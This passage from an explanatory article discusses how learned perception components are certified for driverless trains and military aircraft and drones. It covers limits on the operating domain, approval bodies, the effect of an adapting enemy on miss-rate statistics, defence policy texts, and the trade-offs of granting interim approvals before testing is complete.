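| Tests or measurements available | 9 | Wrong labels, biased data, overfitting, lack of robustness, lack of explainability |
| Reviews, documents and established practice | 8 | Incomplete ODD, untrustworthy data sources, poor model design |
| Not demonstrated | 4 | Gap between synthetic and real data, corner cases, uncertainty, data drift |
| Judged irrelevant | 1 | Concept drift |

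The four failures are serious because they affect much of the safety argument. *safe.trAIn*, a summary by the German standards body DIN, explains that the project validated its fully automated system in a virtual test field. Unless someone can show how far synthetic images differ from real ones, it is unclear how well those results apply to a real train.

Some of the successes also look optimistic. Researchers have found that popular explanation methods can miss a planted fault, yet Zeller and Schnitzer count explainability among the weaknesses that existing methods can handle. They dismiss concept drift because people will not evolve during the life of a train. This is fair for detecting people, but a driverless train may also have to read signals, whose meanings a railway can change. They acknowledge that the list may be incomplete and that experts have to set many of the thresholds by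 judgement. They give no detection rates or distances, so their results cannot show whether the detector would do better than a driver.

The project contributed to a future code of practice. According to VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, it led to specifications for terminology (DIN DKE SPEC 99002) and for the operational design domain, or ODD (DIN DKE SPEC 99004).

### Fencing in the problem

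Railways can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing where driverless trains run. Boucault and colleagues write that fully automatic metros have carried passengers since the 1980s, beginning in Kobe and Lille, with special equipment on the train and the track. The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless ore trains across the Australian desert, and Lahneche and colleagues note that these trains have no obstacle detection because the land is empty.

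The German project AutomatedTrain takes a similar approach. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, a programme to digitalise the country's railways, describes driverless trips without passengers between the sidings and the first or last station, at no more than 40 km/h. At a quarter of the speed, the stopping distance is a sixteenth as long, or about 88 metres. The trains also run under the European Train Control System, which sets how far each one may go, so the detector does not need to identify other trains. Engineers are fitting the equipment to two prototypes. Each restriction removes part of the ODD, and a company can lift the restrictions one at a time as it gathers evidence.

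Armed forces can do this for some uses, such as a network in a hangar that checks engine blades for cracks, but not for combat, where the enemy influences the operating conditions.

### Who approves a military system

Several bodies share responsibility for approving military systems. Suppose an air force wants a transport aircraft fitted with the runway detector, and an armed drone whose network recognises military vehicles. A military airworthiness authority, such as Britain's Military Aviation Authority, judges whether each aircraft is safe to fly. A procurement agency, such as the French one that took part in the DEEL workgroup, decides whether the contractor has met the contract's requirements. The drone's weapon also undergoes a legal review, because Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to determine whether a new weapon would break international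 law. The EU AI Act does not apply to either aircraft if it is used exclusively for military purposes.

These reviews evaluate the same network against different criteria. The airworthiness authority assesses whether the drone might crash on a village, while the lawyers assess whether its operators can distinguish a tank from a school bus. A low overall error rate would not be enough to answer either question.

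### An opponent who chooses the input

Suppose the drone's network misses 2 percent of vehicles in the open and 70 percent of those under a certain kind of netting. If 1 percent of the vehicles in the test data are under such nets, the measured miss rate is

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 70% ≈ 2.7%.

An opponent who discovers the weakness can put nets over every vehicle, which raises the miss rate to 70 percent even though the network has not changed. Weather also shifts the distribution of inputs, but an opponent can look for the shift that does the most harm.

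This undermines the statistics on which civil certification relies. The 3/n rule is valid only if future trials resemble past ones, and the opponent has good reason to make them different. Testers therefore need a team that plays the enemy with a realistic budget, and they should report the system's worst result against that team as well as its average. Even the worst result soon becomes outdated. If the enemy captures a drone, it can test nets and paint patterns on the network itself until something works. It can also trigger the drone's out-of-distribution monitor with cheap decoys until the crew ignores the alarms.

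The original US directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, already listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. An enemy can also make a learned component fail without interfering with the electronics, for instance by changing what is in the camera's view.

### Scarce data and overridden limits

The makers of the drone have few images of the vehicles that matter most. They might obtain only twelve photographs of an enemy's new tank. Even if the network recognises all twelve, the makers can say with 95 percent confidence only that it misses at most 22 percent of such tanks, and this assumes the twelve are typical. Secrecy makes this worse because allies may refuse to share their photographs, which can reveal where the camera was, and an outside assessor may not have clearance to see the images.

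The ODD is also less binding than in civil aviation. An airline can cancel a flight when the weather is outside the runway detector's limits. A commander who has to evacuate wounded soldiers from a damaged airstrip at night may order the landing anyway, and may be right to. The makers' evidence does not cover that landing, but they can measure how quickly the detector gets worse beyond each limit, so that the commander knows whether landing half an hour after sunset means twice as many errors or a hundred times as many. The detector should also stay on outside its limits, with a warning to the crew on the display.

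### What the defence texts require

Britain's main policy is the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, including understanding, reliability and the mitigation of bias and harm. According to the summary in *Principles into Practice*, by a military ethics project that worked with the ministry's laboratory, staff must be suitably qualified and experienced, and designs should let operators understand and predict what a system does. The policy's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public. Cockburn and Farrow's *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026) reviews the requirements of the first part and describes practical difficulties in applying them.

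The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapon systems, so it would apply to the armed drone but not to the transport's runway detector. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart for these decisions and a working group, but did not impose major new limits on development.

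That text may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. No new version seems to have appeared by early October, a month after the 3 September deadline. Annual reviews make sense for a fast-moving technology, but the rules could change several times during the development of a weapon that takes five years.

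NATO revised its AI strategy in 2024 and kept the six principles of responsible use it had adopted in 2021. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, a 2025 European Defence Agency paper with technical annexes, is a non-binding guide for EU countries.

| Text | Data | Robustness | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, JSP 936 | Reduce the risk of unintended bias | Systems must be demonstrably reliable and robust | The people concerned must understand the system well enough for their role |
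| US, Directive 3000.09 | Use data sources that others can audit | Test in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts | Trained operators must readily understand the controls and the system's status |
| NATO principles | Minimise unintended bias in applications and data | Test within well-defined uses over the whole life cycle | Applications must be appropriately understandable and open to review |
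| European Defence Agency | Record where data came from and analyse data sets | Assess weakness to adversarial attack | Explain how the system reached its output, and estimate how well it does so |

The American requirement to test against an adaptive enemy is the most useful entry, because it covers the problem that separates combat from civil transport. None of the texts sets a general pass mark for a learned component, such as a maximum miss rate or a minimum amount of data. The European Defence Agency often refers readers to general ISO documents for definitions and measurements. Without such a pass mark, the drone's makers have to agree the numbers with each customer, much as civil applicants do with EASA, but usually in secret.

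### Delay as a risk

Military authorities accept more risk when the need is greater. Under Directive 3000.09, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's memorandum on defences against drones, signed on 28 September 2026, applies similar reasoning to routine approvals. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and officials are to issue interim approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk.

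Using a defence system before testing is complete can save more lives than it loses, depending on how often attacks occur. Suppose a system would stop 80 percent of drone attacks that each kill two people on average, but has a 1 percent chance each month of shooting down a friendly aircraft with three people on board. Further testing would take six months. At a base that suffers one attack a month, using the system during those six months would save about 9.6 lives and lose about 0.18 on average. At a base that expects one attack in ten years, it would save about 0.08 and lose about 0.18, so the commander there should wait for the tests.

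Only tests can establish the 1 percent figure, and an interim approval cuts testing short. If the true chance were 60 percent a month, early use would cause more deaths than it prevented, even at the first base. A commander can therefore reasonably accept a known risk in an emergency, but has much less reason to be confident about an unmeasured one.

The memorandum also forbids the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This rule is not specific to learned components, and "material change" needs a definition for them. Retraining a model leaves the sensors and code unchanged but invalidates most of the old test results. Moving a drone detector from a desert base to a harbour full of gulls changes nothing in the system, but it could greatly change the error rate.

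Authority over testing may shift too. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate proposal for a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests. The command that wanted a weapon in service could then also test it. A European railway company, by contrast, has to submit its risk assessment to an independent body.
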